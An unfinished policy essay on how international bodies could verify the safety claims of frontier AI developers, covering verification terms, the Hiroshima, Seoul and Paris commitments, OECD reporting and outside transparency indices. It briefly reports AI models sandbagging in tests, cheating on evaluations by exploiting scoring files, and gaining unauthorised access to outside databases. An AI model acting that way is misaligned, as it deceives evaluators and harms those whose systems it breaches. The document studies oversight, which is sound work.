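# How international bodies can collect and verify safety information from frontier AI developers

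## What there is to check, and who can check it

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. There are only a few of them, partly because these models are so expensive to develop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI and its risks, puts the cost of a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars and says this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The United States produced 64.5% of the notable models released in 2024, and China produced 24.2%. People almost everywhere use AI models, and a model from one country can do harm in another.

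Several governments want shared standards, meaning rules or promises on safety or testing that apply to developers in more than one country. Such standards are worth little unless someone can check whether developers follow them. An international body could do this. Here, that means an organisation, forum or network through which several states act together, with or without a treaty. It might be an existing body or one of the new institutions proposed during 2026. Either way, it would start from a weak position, because the company being checked holds most of the evidence.

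### What a developer knows

Performance information shows what a model can do. The usual example is test scores, which companies publish in large numbers because high scores help sell the product. Safety information covers a model's risks, safeguards and incidents, as well as the developer's own practices, and is harder to obtain.

A developer knows what data it trained a model on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Outsiders often know none of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives legitimate reasons for withholding such information, such as protecting intellectual property and the security of the model, but notes that secrecy can also hide bad practice, including the use of unlicensed data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers already withhold details of how someone might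 misuse a model to make chemical or biological weapons, because those details would help someone do it. So an international body can't simply demand that companies publish everything, and needs a way to handle confidential information.

Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or left out bad results. If a developer reports that its model failed most of a set of hacking tasks, a reader would want to know how many attempts the model got, what tools it had, and whether its safeguards were on, because any of these could change the score a good deal.

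Leading companies use internal AI systems that are more capable than the ones they sell and that nobody outside has seen. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes developers' growing reliance on such models for engineering and AI research, and argues that policymakers cannot assess the risks of this use without specific reports on it. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), legal duties apply mainly when a company releases a system to outsiders. Internal use also lacks the public scrutiny that comes with a release, which often leads companies to make improvements.

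The last item on the list is incidents, some of which have already happened. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, records that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The victim of such an intrusion may notice it, but the developer is much better placed to reconstruct what the model was doing beforehand.

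Much about a model is also unknown to its developer. Researchers cannot yet reliably explain why a model produces a given output, and experiments have found models that perform worse in tests than they do elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. An outsider can establish that a company ran a test and reported the result honestly, but it is harder to establish whether the result shows what the model can do.

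### One claim, four words

A hypothetical company, Developer A, has its headquarters in one state and sells in many. A shared standard requires it to test whether each new model can attack computer networks without human direction. If the model succeeds more often than a set rate, Developer A may release it only with safeguards that an outsider has tested. Developer A launches a new model and announces, "We tested this model before release."

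The announcement is a disclosure, meaning information the developer gives whether or not anyone checks it. Adding a forty-page annex of scores would make the disclosure fuller but would not verify it.

An evaluation is a test of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Suppose Developer A announced that it had run one in January. A national AI institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, could run another in March with its own attack tasks. Even if that second evaluation were excellent, it would not confirm that Developer A had run the first.

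Verification means checking a developer's claim against evidence that the developer does not fully control. Brundage and colleagues define it as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. For example, if a developer says it tested a model before launch, a verifier would check whether the test happened, whether it happened before the launch, and whether it was run on the version that customers now use. An outside testing firm's logs and private interviews with the engineers would help to settle these questions.

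An audit is broader, with an outsider using non-public information to examine the developer's claims and practices together. The auditor of Developer A would ask who judged the test adequate, whether managers saw the failures, and whether some models never underwent the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts reviews by a company's own staff as audits, while Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" only for work by third parties with deep access. The narrower sense is the useful one for an international body, because an internal review leaves all the evidence with the developer.

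"Verification" causes more confusion, because it is also an arms control term. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also deals mainly with states, but notes that a government could use the same methods to regulate companies at home. A footnote in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN agency for telecommunications, allows for either states or developers as the parties under examination. Whether AI verification is feasible depends partly on who is being checked, because checking the test logs of a company that has agreed to open them is much easier than checking the data centres of a rival power.

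### Five links

The rule on cyber testing needs five things to work, each depending on the one before: a standard, a claim, evidence, a check and a consequence.

The standard specifies what Developer A must test and which result triggers the requirement for safeguards. The claim is Developer A's statement that it has complied, and it must be specific enough that someone could find it false. "We tested this model before release" is too vague, because ten minutes of testing an early version would make it true. A better claim states the version, the tasks, the date and the success rate. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governance goals can become concrete, checkable claims before it discusses ways of verifying them.

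Evidence is whatever bears on a developer's safety claim, such as logs of each test attempt and a record of which version of the model the testers used. Someone with the skill to read the evidence and no stake in the result then checks the claim against it. The consequence comes last, and may be a delayed release, a fine from a regulator, or the loss of a large customer to another developer.

A failure in any one of the five links can undermine the check, even if the other four hold. If the standard lets Developer A choose its own tasks, it can choose easy ones. A true claim, backed by genuine logs and an honest auditor, would then not show whether the model can attack a network. If the claim covers only the models on sale, it leaves out any stronger model in internal use. If Developer A selects the evidence, the checker may see the ten attempts that failed and miss the thirty that succeeded.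 A checker who hopes for next year's contract may see all forty and still write a lenient report. If no consequence follows, Developer A can receive an accurate report that its model is over the limit and release the model anyway.

Singer and colleagues explain that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is partly meant to produce evidence for later policy. A finding that carries no penalty may therefore still shape the next law, even though it failed to restrain this release.

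### The UN board's brief

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a six-page brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, is the fullest short treatment of verification from within the UN system. The board, made up of independent scientists who advise the Secretary-General, published it on 13 June 2025 with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the UN's position. The brief defines verification as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". For frontier AI, that covers claims about training, safety testing, test results and use, and the checking must not compromise the system's security or the company's proprietary information.

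The board sorts the mechanisms into four groups. Human-led audits need some access and some trust. Software mechanisms create records that are hard to falsify, possibly using cryptography. Hardware mechanisms provide evidence of a developer's actions from the computing equipment itself. Whistleblower protections let employees speak credibly about whether their employer's claims are true.

Most of the brief concerns computing power, or "compute", which is physical and countable. Its supply is also concentrated, with a single manufacturer, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Under one scheme in the brief, developers would notify their host government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable model. The companies that rent out compute would confirm the notification before granting access. This would reveal that Developer A was about to train a large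 new model, but not whether the finished model could break into a network. Audits, reliable records and whistleblowers are more useful for answering that question, and the board lists compliance with safety-testing protocols among the things that outsiders can verify now or in the near future.

The board acknowledges that current techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings and that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. It also notes that a developer could avoid some hardware checks by renting data centres in another jurisdiction, and that equipment used between rival states would have to detect tampering. Expert estimates for hardware that could serve such rivals range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible, a range too wide to justify planning around the optimistic end. Governments and companies may also resist checks for fear of exposing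 strategic secrets. The brief does not cover the political challenges of the board's notification scheme, which for an international body include the basic question of what right it has to ask Developer A for anything.

### Four routes to a company

A treaty binds the states that consent to it, and a company ordinarily cannot become a party. Some treaties give companies rights, such as a foreign investor's right to bring a claim against a state, but duties usually reach companies through national law. In the agreements on regulation that Harack and colleagues analyse, states regulate AI by shared rules, and each state tries to prove its compliance to the others. A treaty on cyber testing would therefore require Developer A's home state, the state whose law governs its headquarters and main operations, to make the developer run its tests. If Developer A cheated, other governments would complain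 to the home state, which Developer A might have deceived as well.

An international body can avoid some of this by asking for the developer's consent. In November 2026, companies and governments signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six states and ten companies had backed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China had not signed, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. Relying on consent requires no new law, but it covers only the developers who are willing, on terms they accept.

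A developer's home government can do more, because it can compel the company to cooperate. Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can verify their claims. Singer and colleagues note that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. This is harder for an international body to build on, because American states cannot make treaties and any treaty would have to go through the federal government. A home government also has an interest in the success of its own companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that governments increasingly treat AI development as economically and strategically important, and may hesitate over safety measures that could slow it if they think other countries are not adopting similar ones.

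States where Developer A sells its products have a different kind of leverage, because they can deny it access to their markets. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* lists the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, along with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as a source of non-public reports to regulators on internal AI use. A state that buys a developer's products can therefore also ask about models it will never be offered. But states with smaller markets have less leverage, and a government also needs people who can understand the answers. The Next Web (2026) reported a separate UN scientific panel's warning that poorer nations may be unable to inspect or audit the systems they increasingly depend on. An international body could help such states by making a single request on behalf of many of them.

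The remaining route is for a body with no inspectors to say what an audit must cover and rely on a private auditor's findings. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that signatories of a White House accord agreed on 3 December 2026 to engage an external auditor of model safety by the end of that month. Google and Meta, which are absent from the Paris Call, attended the meeting. None of the milestones in CNA's report requires the auditor to share its findings with another government or an international body. The terms of the auditor's contract matter as much as the hiring. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information, usually under terms that the public never sees.

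## Writing standards that can be checked

Governments and developers have produced three main sets of voluntary international promises on AI safety: the Hiroshima Code of Conduct in 2023, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024 and the Paris Call in November 2026. Reactions from customers, journalists and lawmakers can still hurt a company that breaks a promise, but someone first has to show that the company broke it, and most of the wording in these documents makes that difficult.

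### Hiroshima and Seoul

The G7, a forum of seven large advanced economies, issued the Hiroshima Code under Japan's presidency. The official text, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives organisations that build the most advanced AI systems voluntary guidance to follow in proportion to risk. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a reference page from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, lists the code's eleven actions, which include identifying risks, watching for vulnerabilities after release, reporting publicly, securing systems, marking the origin of AI-made content and funding safety research. Companies can describe how they apply the code in a questionnaire run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states.

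The first action is for developers to take "appropriate measures" to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks before and after release. If Developer A gave its new model one afternoon of cyber testing, it could call that appropriate, because the code sets no minimum and lets each company judge its own level of risk. An outsider could prove a breach only if Developer A had done nothing, and would need the company's records to do so. The code is therefore more useful for deciding what rules should cover than as a set of rules.

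Sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) at a summit in Seoul that May, and a few more joined later. The first signatories included Google and Meta, which did not join the Paris Call, and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer. Each company promised to set thresholds, the levels of severe risk it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to publish them in a safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's own rules on which risks it tests for and what it does at each level.

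The strongest clause is a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't keep below the thresholds. Whether an outsider could catch Developer A breaking this promise depends on how its framework defines those thresholds. Someone with the test logs could check a threshold such as success on more than 20% of a named set of hacking tasks, but if the threshold is "significant help to attackers", Developer A decides what is significant. Developer A can also raise a threshold just before a launch and stay within its promise, although anyone who kept the earlier version of the framework would notice the change.

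The Seoul signatories also promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. This promise was much easier to check because anyone could look for the document on the company's website once the date had passed.

### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. About 50 people took part, many by video. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) quotes his three priorities: better independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after a serious incident, and accountability for the companies that develop the models.

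The declaration, which the French president's office (the Élysée) published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), turns these priorities into commitments. The signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of human control. They will also publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public repository. According to the full text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the repository could hold test methods, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results.

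A repository like this would help an international body a lot, because the body could compare companies without negotiating with each one. But the declaration does not specify who will run the repository, when it will open or who decides which findings are sensitive. If Developer A decides, it could withhold the results of its hacking tests, sometimes for good reason, though outsiders would probably want those results most. The declaration includes no timetable or sanctions, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué gave none either.

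It is hard to establish who signed because the published lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the six governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. It also lists four civil society groups alongside the ten companies, and states that the declaration is still open to new endorsements. The Dutch list, dated a day later, has nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits one company, Sakana AI.

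The Dutch list may actually be a list of attendees. *KI-Risiken*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, names the eight foreign governments whose leaders took part, and those eight plus France are the same nine as on the Dutch list. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, also said that Japan had decided not to sign, according to Elbalad News' *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The United Kingdom and Sierra Leone may have signed late.

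The wording varies between official copies. The French and Dutch versions list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version omits it. An international body would have to establish what each party had promised before it could check whether those promises were kept.

In the clause that matters most for verification, developers commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer whose existing practice is to allow no outside evaluation could refuse every request and argue that it had kept its commitment, which would be hard to disprove.

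The promise on shutdown is firmer. Developers commit to having mechanisms that can stop the models under their control, including during training and internal use, and an inspector could ask Developer A to demonstrate one. But the declaration specifies neither a time limit for a shutdown nor any event that would require one.

Critics have focused on enforcement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Call lacks enforcement power, and notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau does not object to the content but expects the Call to fail unless regulators follow it up. He may well be right, but regulators would not be enough. A fine for breaching the clause on outside testing would rarely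 apply, because the clause's qualifications give a company so many ways to deny a breach.

### Rules on documents, processes, results and outcomes

A rule on documents requires a company to write or publish something, as the Seoul Commitments did with safety frameworks. Checking that the document exists takes minutes and needs no cooperation from the company, but an expert needs perhaps a few days to judge its quality. A company could technically comply by publishing forty pages of general statements that commit it to nothing.

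Rules on processes govern how a company works. For example, Developer A might have to finish its cyber test before a release and show the results to a named executive. The Paris Call has several provisions of this kind, including rigorous internal red-teaming, in which staff attack their own system to find its weaknesses. To check compliance, an outsider needs records and private interviews, which probably requires weeks of skilled work and the company's cooperation. The weakness is that Developer A can hold every required meeting and ignore what it hears there.

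A rule on test results sets a score that triggers a duty. Checking it properly means rerunning the test, or at least rescoring the logs, which requires access to the model, computing power and people who understand hacking. These costs recur with each new model. A developer could technically comply by training the model on the test tasks, or by giving it poor tools so that it scores below its real ability.

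Rules on outcomes, such as a ban on releasing a model that breaks into other people's networks, concern what happens in the world. They come closest to what the public cares about, and developers can't satisfy them with paperwork. But evidence of a violation comes after the harm, and investigators may struggle to trace an attack to a particular model. A year without reported incidents also proves little, since severe incidents are rare and a company that keeps poor logs will find fewer of them. The Paris Call's commitment to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage across borders could eventually support such rules.

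For Developer A, a rule on results matters most, because the score determines whether the model needs safeguards. That rule still depends on rules about process, which stop the company from testing the wrong version or testing too late.

### Why a score needs its test conditions

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

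A model cheats when it gets credit by exploiting the test instead of doing the task, for instance by finding the file that holds the answers. A tester could count that attempt as a failure, count it as a success or discard it. Counting it as a failure seems natural if the test measures whether the model can do the task honestly. On a hacking test, that could be a serious mistake, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some ability to hack. A standard for Developer A should therefore specify how to score such attempts and require the company to report them separately.

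The ARC Prize Foundation's results for another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, show how much a score can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages its tools and memory. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, with the foundation's standard harness, and 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A company could accurately report either score.

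Whether a company prefers a high or low score depends on the consequences. Under Developer A's rule, a high score on the hacking test brings an obligation, so the company would have a reason to choose the weaker harness. The standard could require two scores, one with a common harness so that outsiders can compare companies, and one with the developer's best harness. The second score should determine whether the limit applies, because a capable attacker will not use poor tools.

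The standard should also fix the other test conditions, including the computing budget and the exact version of the model. Otherwise, readers of the Paris Call's repository could draw false comparisons between results that share a format.

### Six claims for Developer A

Suppose the standard sets 40 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, and a limit of 20%. These numbers are invented, but with numbers like them we can break "We tested this model before release" into claims that someone could show to be false.

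| Developer A's claim | Evidence | Who holds it | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This list has every model we finished training this year, including those for internal use." | Training records, computing bills, staff access logs | Developer A, and its cloud provider if it rents computers | A model in use is missing from the list |
| "We finished the test on 3 March, before release on 20 March, on the version we now sell." | Dated logs and a digital fingerprint of the model | Developer A, and an outside firm with a copy of the fingerprint | The release came first, or the version changed without a new test |
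| "We made all 400 attempts under the standard's conditions, and we ran the test only once." | Complete logs and harness settings | Developer A, and whoever owns the computers used | Attempts are missing, settings differ or another run comes to light |
| "The model succeeded in 92 attempts, or 23%." | The logs, with a sample that the checker scores again | Developer A, then the checker | The checker's count differs by more than the standard allows |
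| "Before release, an outside firm attacked our safeguards, and they stopped at least 95% of its attempts." | The firm's report and logs | The outside firm | There was no report by the release date, or the rate was below 95% |
| "Every customer gets the safeguards that the firm tested." | Settings records and trials from ordinary accounts | Developer A, and anyone with an account | A customer can use the model without them |

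The digital fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's files, and it changes if anyone alters them. Developers often update models after release, so the standard would also have to specify how large a change requires a new test.

A score of 23% triggers the requirement for safeguards but is not itself a breach. If exceeding the limit were an offence, the company would have a stronger reason to hide the result.

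The fifth claim also adds a pass mark. The original rule required only that an outsider had tested the safeguards, so Developer A could have commissioned a test, seen its safeguards fail and released the model anyway.

The third claim includes the number of runs because chance affects the score. Suppose the model's true success rate is 22%, just over the 20% limit. If each attempt is independent, a run of 400 attempts has about an 18% chance of scoring 20% or below. If Developer A runs the test five times, the chance that at least one run scores that low rises to about 63%. Developer A could then publish only that run, with genuine logs, and skip the safeguards. A checker who sees only the published run would find nothing wrong.

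An international body could check a little of this on its own by noting the release date and opening an ordinary customer account. It would depend on records that originate with Developer A to check most of the rest. The first claim is the hardest to check because the body would have to confirm that no other model exists. Computing bills can reveal a large training run missing from the list, but they are less likely to reveal a modified copy of a listed model.

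### Keeping precise rules up to date

The main objection to rules this specific is that they become outdated within months. Once a model scores 99.9% on a test, the test can't show how much better the next model is. A list of tasks written in March also won't cover a hacking technique that appears in July, so Developer A could stay under the limit with a model that is very good at that technique.

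Governments may also object to committing to specific standards. Kihara said Japan refused to sign the Paris Call because nobody should prejudge a specific approach at this stage, and Libnanews reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. If the Paris Call was too specific for Japan, it would be much less likely to accept a fixed limit of 20% on 40 named tasks.

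One reply is to put the duty in the main agreement and the details in an annex. The agreement would require developers to test for autonomous hacking and to add safeguards if the results exceed a limit. A standing technical group would maintain the test tasks, conditions and limit in the annex, and could change them without reopening the agreement. The Montreal Protocol (1987), the treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, is a precedent. Its parties can tighten controls on chemicals it already covers without each state ratifying the change.

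The Hiroshima Code shows why the technical group should review its tasks on a schedule. In a 2023 statement, the G7 leaders promised to review and update the code so that it stayed fit for purpose (govinfo, 2023). *Documents of Achievement*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, says the updates happen "as necessary", so years could pass without one. The group could instead be required to review the tasks every six months and publish each version with its effective date, so that Developer A knows which one applies to a launch. It would need to keep some tasks secret, or companies could train their models on them.

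The Paris Call points to a body that could take on this work, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links national AI institutes and has issued its own guidance on testing. The Call recognises that the network can help make methods and results more comparable. According to Libnanews, the United Kingdom also wants to advance international standards during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies.

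A technical group would be prone to conflicts of interest, because many of the people who know enough to write good hacking tasks work for the developers or hope to. Companies and their home states would also press the group to raise the limit whenever a valuable model was about to exceed it. Publishing the reasons for each change and barring members with a financial stake from voting on it would help, but probably wouldn't fully solve either problem.

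I think precise rules are still better despite these problems, mainly because vague rules also become outdated, and it is harder to notice when they do. If every new model exceeds the 20% limit, the group can see that its tasks have become too easy, whereas it would learn nothing if every developer reported that it took "appropriate measures". A dangerous technique could still be missing from the list, so the agreement should keep a general duty to test for serious cyber risks alongside the specific tasks. That duty would be hard to enforce by itself, but it would stop Developer A from claiming that it had no responsibility for anything missing from the list.

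## Collecting voluntary reports

An international body can get some safety information by asking for it. The OECD has done this since February 2025 through the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework, a voluntary questionnaire on the Hiroshima Code. It has collected reports in two successive years, long enough to see what companies will disclose when they aren't required to answer.

The G7 asked for the reporting scheme in March 2024. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024) describes a trial that summer with 20 organisations from ten countries, including AI developers, universities and compliance firms.

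### From question to publication

Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can report under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) if it is based in an eligible country. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an outside study of the reports, lists the eligible countries as OECD members, members of the Global Partnership on AI, and states that adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China is in none of these groups, so developers based there, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, can't report.

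The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, covering risk identification, security, public reporting, governance and incidents, labelling of AI-made content, safety research, and benefits to society. Most questions needed free-text answers. OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that filling in the questionnaire takes three to four hours. That seems optimistic, given that Microsoft's report ran to 60 pages.

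The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* contains 39 questions. Question 1c, which asks how a company tests whether a model is fit to move beyond development, is the closest to Developer A's rule on cyber testing. But none of the questions asks for a list of the company's models or for a test score, so Developer A could answer all of them without mentioning its new model.

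A company that submits a report attests that, to the best of its knowledge, the report is accurate. According to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff then check that the company is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not assess the substance of the answers, so Developer A would pass if it answered question 1c with "We test all our models rigorously before release".

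The OECD publishes the full report under the company's name and lists the company, with its logo, under the "HAIP Brand". It states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. The OECD can remove a company from the list if it goes more than a year without reporting, ignores a request for further information, knowingly gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with its report. OECD staff don't check the substance of the reports, so they would probably learn of a false answer only if a journalist, a competitor or an employee told them.

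The OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026. OECD (2026) describes it as simpler and more structured, and says it distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. According to a guide for companies from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), the questionnaire keeps its seven sections, but some questions have changed and the form now combines multiple-choice answers with free text.

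According to IT Brief UK, Microsoft says it contributed to the task force behind this version. Companies' advice is useful because they know which questions they can answer, but they also have an interest in being asked questions they can answer comfortably.

### Who has reported

Nineteen organisations had reported by the end of April 2025, and 25 by the end of the year. Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025), in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed 20 of these reports for the OECD that September. According to the OECD's summary of their findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, larger technology firms tended to have more advanced evaluation methods, and developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. These findings are based on the companies' own accounts. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that the reports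 varied widely and attributed this partly to the unstructured form.

More than 50 organisations pledged to complete the second version, and the OECD set 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for its next review. It published 31 reports on 2 October and four more in November. On 30 November, the OECD's list included 2026 reports from 16 of the 25 organisations that had reported in 2025, and from only about 20 of those that had pledged. The page did not mention a finished review, so the OECD may still be working on it.

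OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years. Google reported in 2025 and probably again in 2026, and the Canadian developer Cohere reported for the first time in 2026. Amazon's only report dates from 31 October 2025. Amazon had pledged to file another, which was overdue by the end of November. Mistral had also pledged to report but had never done so. Meta and xAI had neither reported nor pledged to.

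Many of the other participants are far from the frontier, including RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Ten of the 35 reports from 2026 came from organisations in France, which held the G7 presidency that year. No French organisation had reported in 2025. A government can probably bring in quite a few companies by promoting the scheme at home, although France did not bring in Mistral, its best-known developer.

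### Three answers to the same question

The reports from April 2025 show how differently companies can treat question 1c. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the whole answer is one sentence directing the reader to a section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. Most of the report's other answers do the same. Bogen and colleagues counted ten pages in Anthropic's report, 28 in Google's and 30 in OpenAI's.

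OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has a much longer answer, which describes both human and automated red-teaming. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, access to versions of the model over several months. The report also names outside organisations that have tested OpenAI's models, including the American and British AI safety institutes, METR and Apollo, and links to a document with some of their findings.

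Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists risks the company tests its models for, including offensive hacking and self-proliferation, a model's ability to spread copies of itself. It also describes the work of Google's internal red teams. Google adds that outside groups designed their own tests for Gemini 1.5, with some working full-time and others one or two days a week.

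OpenAI's list of testers is useful because readers can ask the testers to verify it. METR, for example, could confirm or deny that it tested a particular model. The number of languages indicates the scale of the work, but OpenAI doesn't explain in its answer what the red-teamers found or whether any finding delayed the launch.

None of the three answers gives a success rate on a hacking test or shows that every model went through the same process. OpenAI writes that it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant". If a finding is missing, a reader can't tell whether there was no test or OpenAI considered the result too sensitive or embarrassing to publish.

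Anthropic's report is short, but the company did not necessarily disclose the least. It publishes a document on the capabilities and safety of each new model, and has some reason not to copy all of that into a questionnaire. But the 2025 report links to the hub, which Anthropic last updated on 23 July 2026, so the linked text may have changed. To compare Anthropic's practices in 2025 and 2026, an international body would need to have saved a copy of the hub in 2025.

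Bogen and colleagues found similar problems across the 24 reports they read. The reports rarely included figures such as error rates, and most companies didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Some of the companies best able to give detailed answers gave less detail than smaller ones. Thirteen reports described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information about particular models, and one concentrated more on models. About a third used links extensively.

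Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified responsibilities and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. These changes may well make a company safer, but they give an outside body very little to check.

### Scores from outside

Outsiders can also collect what companies publish and score it, whether or not the companies take part. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, uses 100 indicators, each worth one point. They cover subjects such as training data, computing power, and how a company monitors the use of its models. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each.

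This kind of scoring can be much stricter than the OECD's checks. One indicator concerns how a developer acquires its training data. OpenAI had said that o3 and o4-mini were trained on diverse datasets, including public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the index, gives this statement a score of zero, whereas the OECD would have accepted it as a complete answer.

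The score dropped from 58 to 40 partly because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. A bigger problem for a body concerned with safety is that the index measures openness rather than safety. Developer A could score well by publishing every detail of a very weak hacking test, and IBM's score of 95 doesn't show that its models are safer than OpenAI's.

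In its AI Safety Index, the non-profit Future of Life Institute tries to judge how safely companies develop AI. A panel of independent experts reads public information and the companies' answers to a survey, then grades each company on the scale used in American schools. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers received a D or D-. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI systems far more capable than today's.

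These grades depend on the judgement of a small panel, and other experts might weigh the same evidence differently. The institute also organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful models, which gives companies an easy reason to dismiss a bad grade.

A narrower review by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society, examines what 13 providers publish about the effects of their models after release. It draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to assess practices such as sharing usage information and reporting incidents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

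Outside scorers can lower a company's score for not disclosing information, but they usually can't find out what it left out. Their main advantage is that they can also score companies that don't submit reports. The Future of Life Institute graded Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, none of which are on the OECD's list.

An intergovernmental body would find it harder to publish grades, because its members may include the companies' home states. According to the OECD's summary, participants in its scheme also strongly objected to ranking, arguing that it could penalise honesty and deter companies from taking part. The concern is reasonable, because a company that admits its model succeeded in 23% of hacking attempts could rank below one that only describes its commitment to testing. But a scorer can largely avoid this by rewarding the disclosure itself and giving no credit for vague answers.

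### Open and closed questions

Free text makes sense for a scheme that includes both OpenAI and a preparatory school. It lets organisations describe practices that the questions don't mention, but it makes the answers hard to compare and easy to pad.

Closed questions can be just as uninformative. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all answered yes to question 1d, which is about whether a company uses incident reports to help identify risks. Asking for facts that are likely to differ between companies would be more useful. For each model released that year, Developer A could give the figures behind its six claims, such as the test date and success rate, and use free text to explain anything unusual.

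Bogen and colleagues recommend a mix of structured and open questions, with examples of good answers and a minimum level of detail for some questions. They suggest follow-up questions, such as who makes decisions in high-risk situations and whether safety teams are independent of commercial pressure. They also want companies to separate current practices from planned ones. A form could include an option to decline to answer, since an open refusal is easier to spot than a long statement of company values that avoids the question.

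### Attaching evidence

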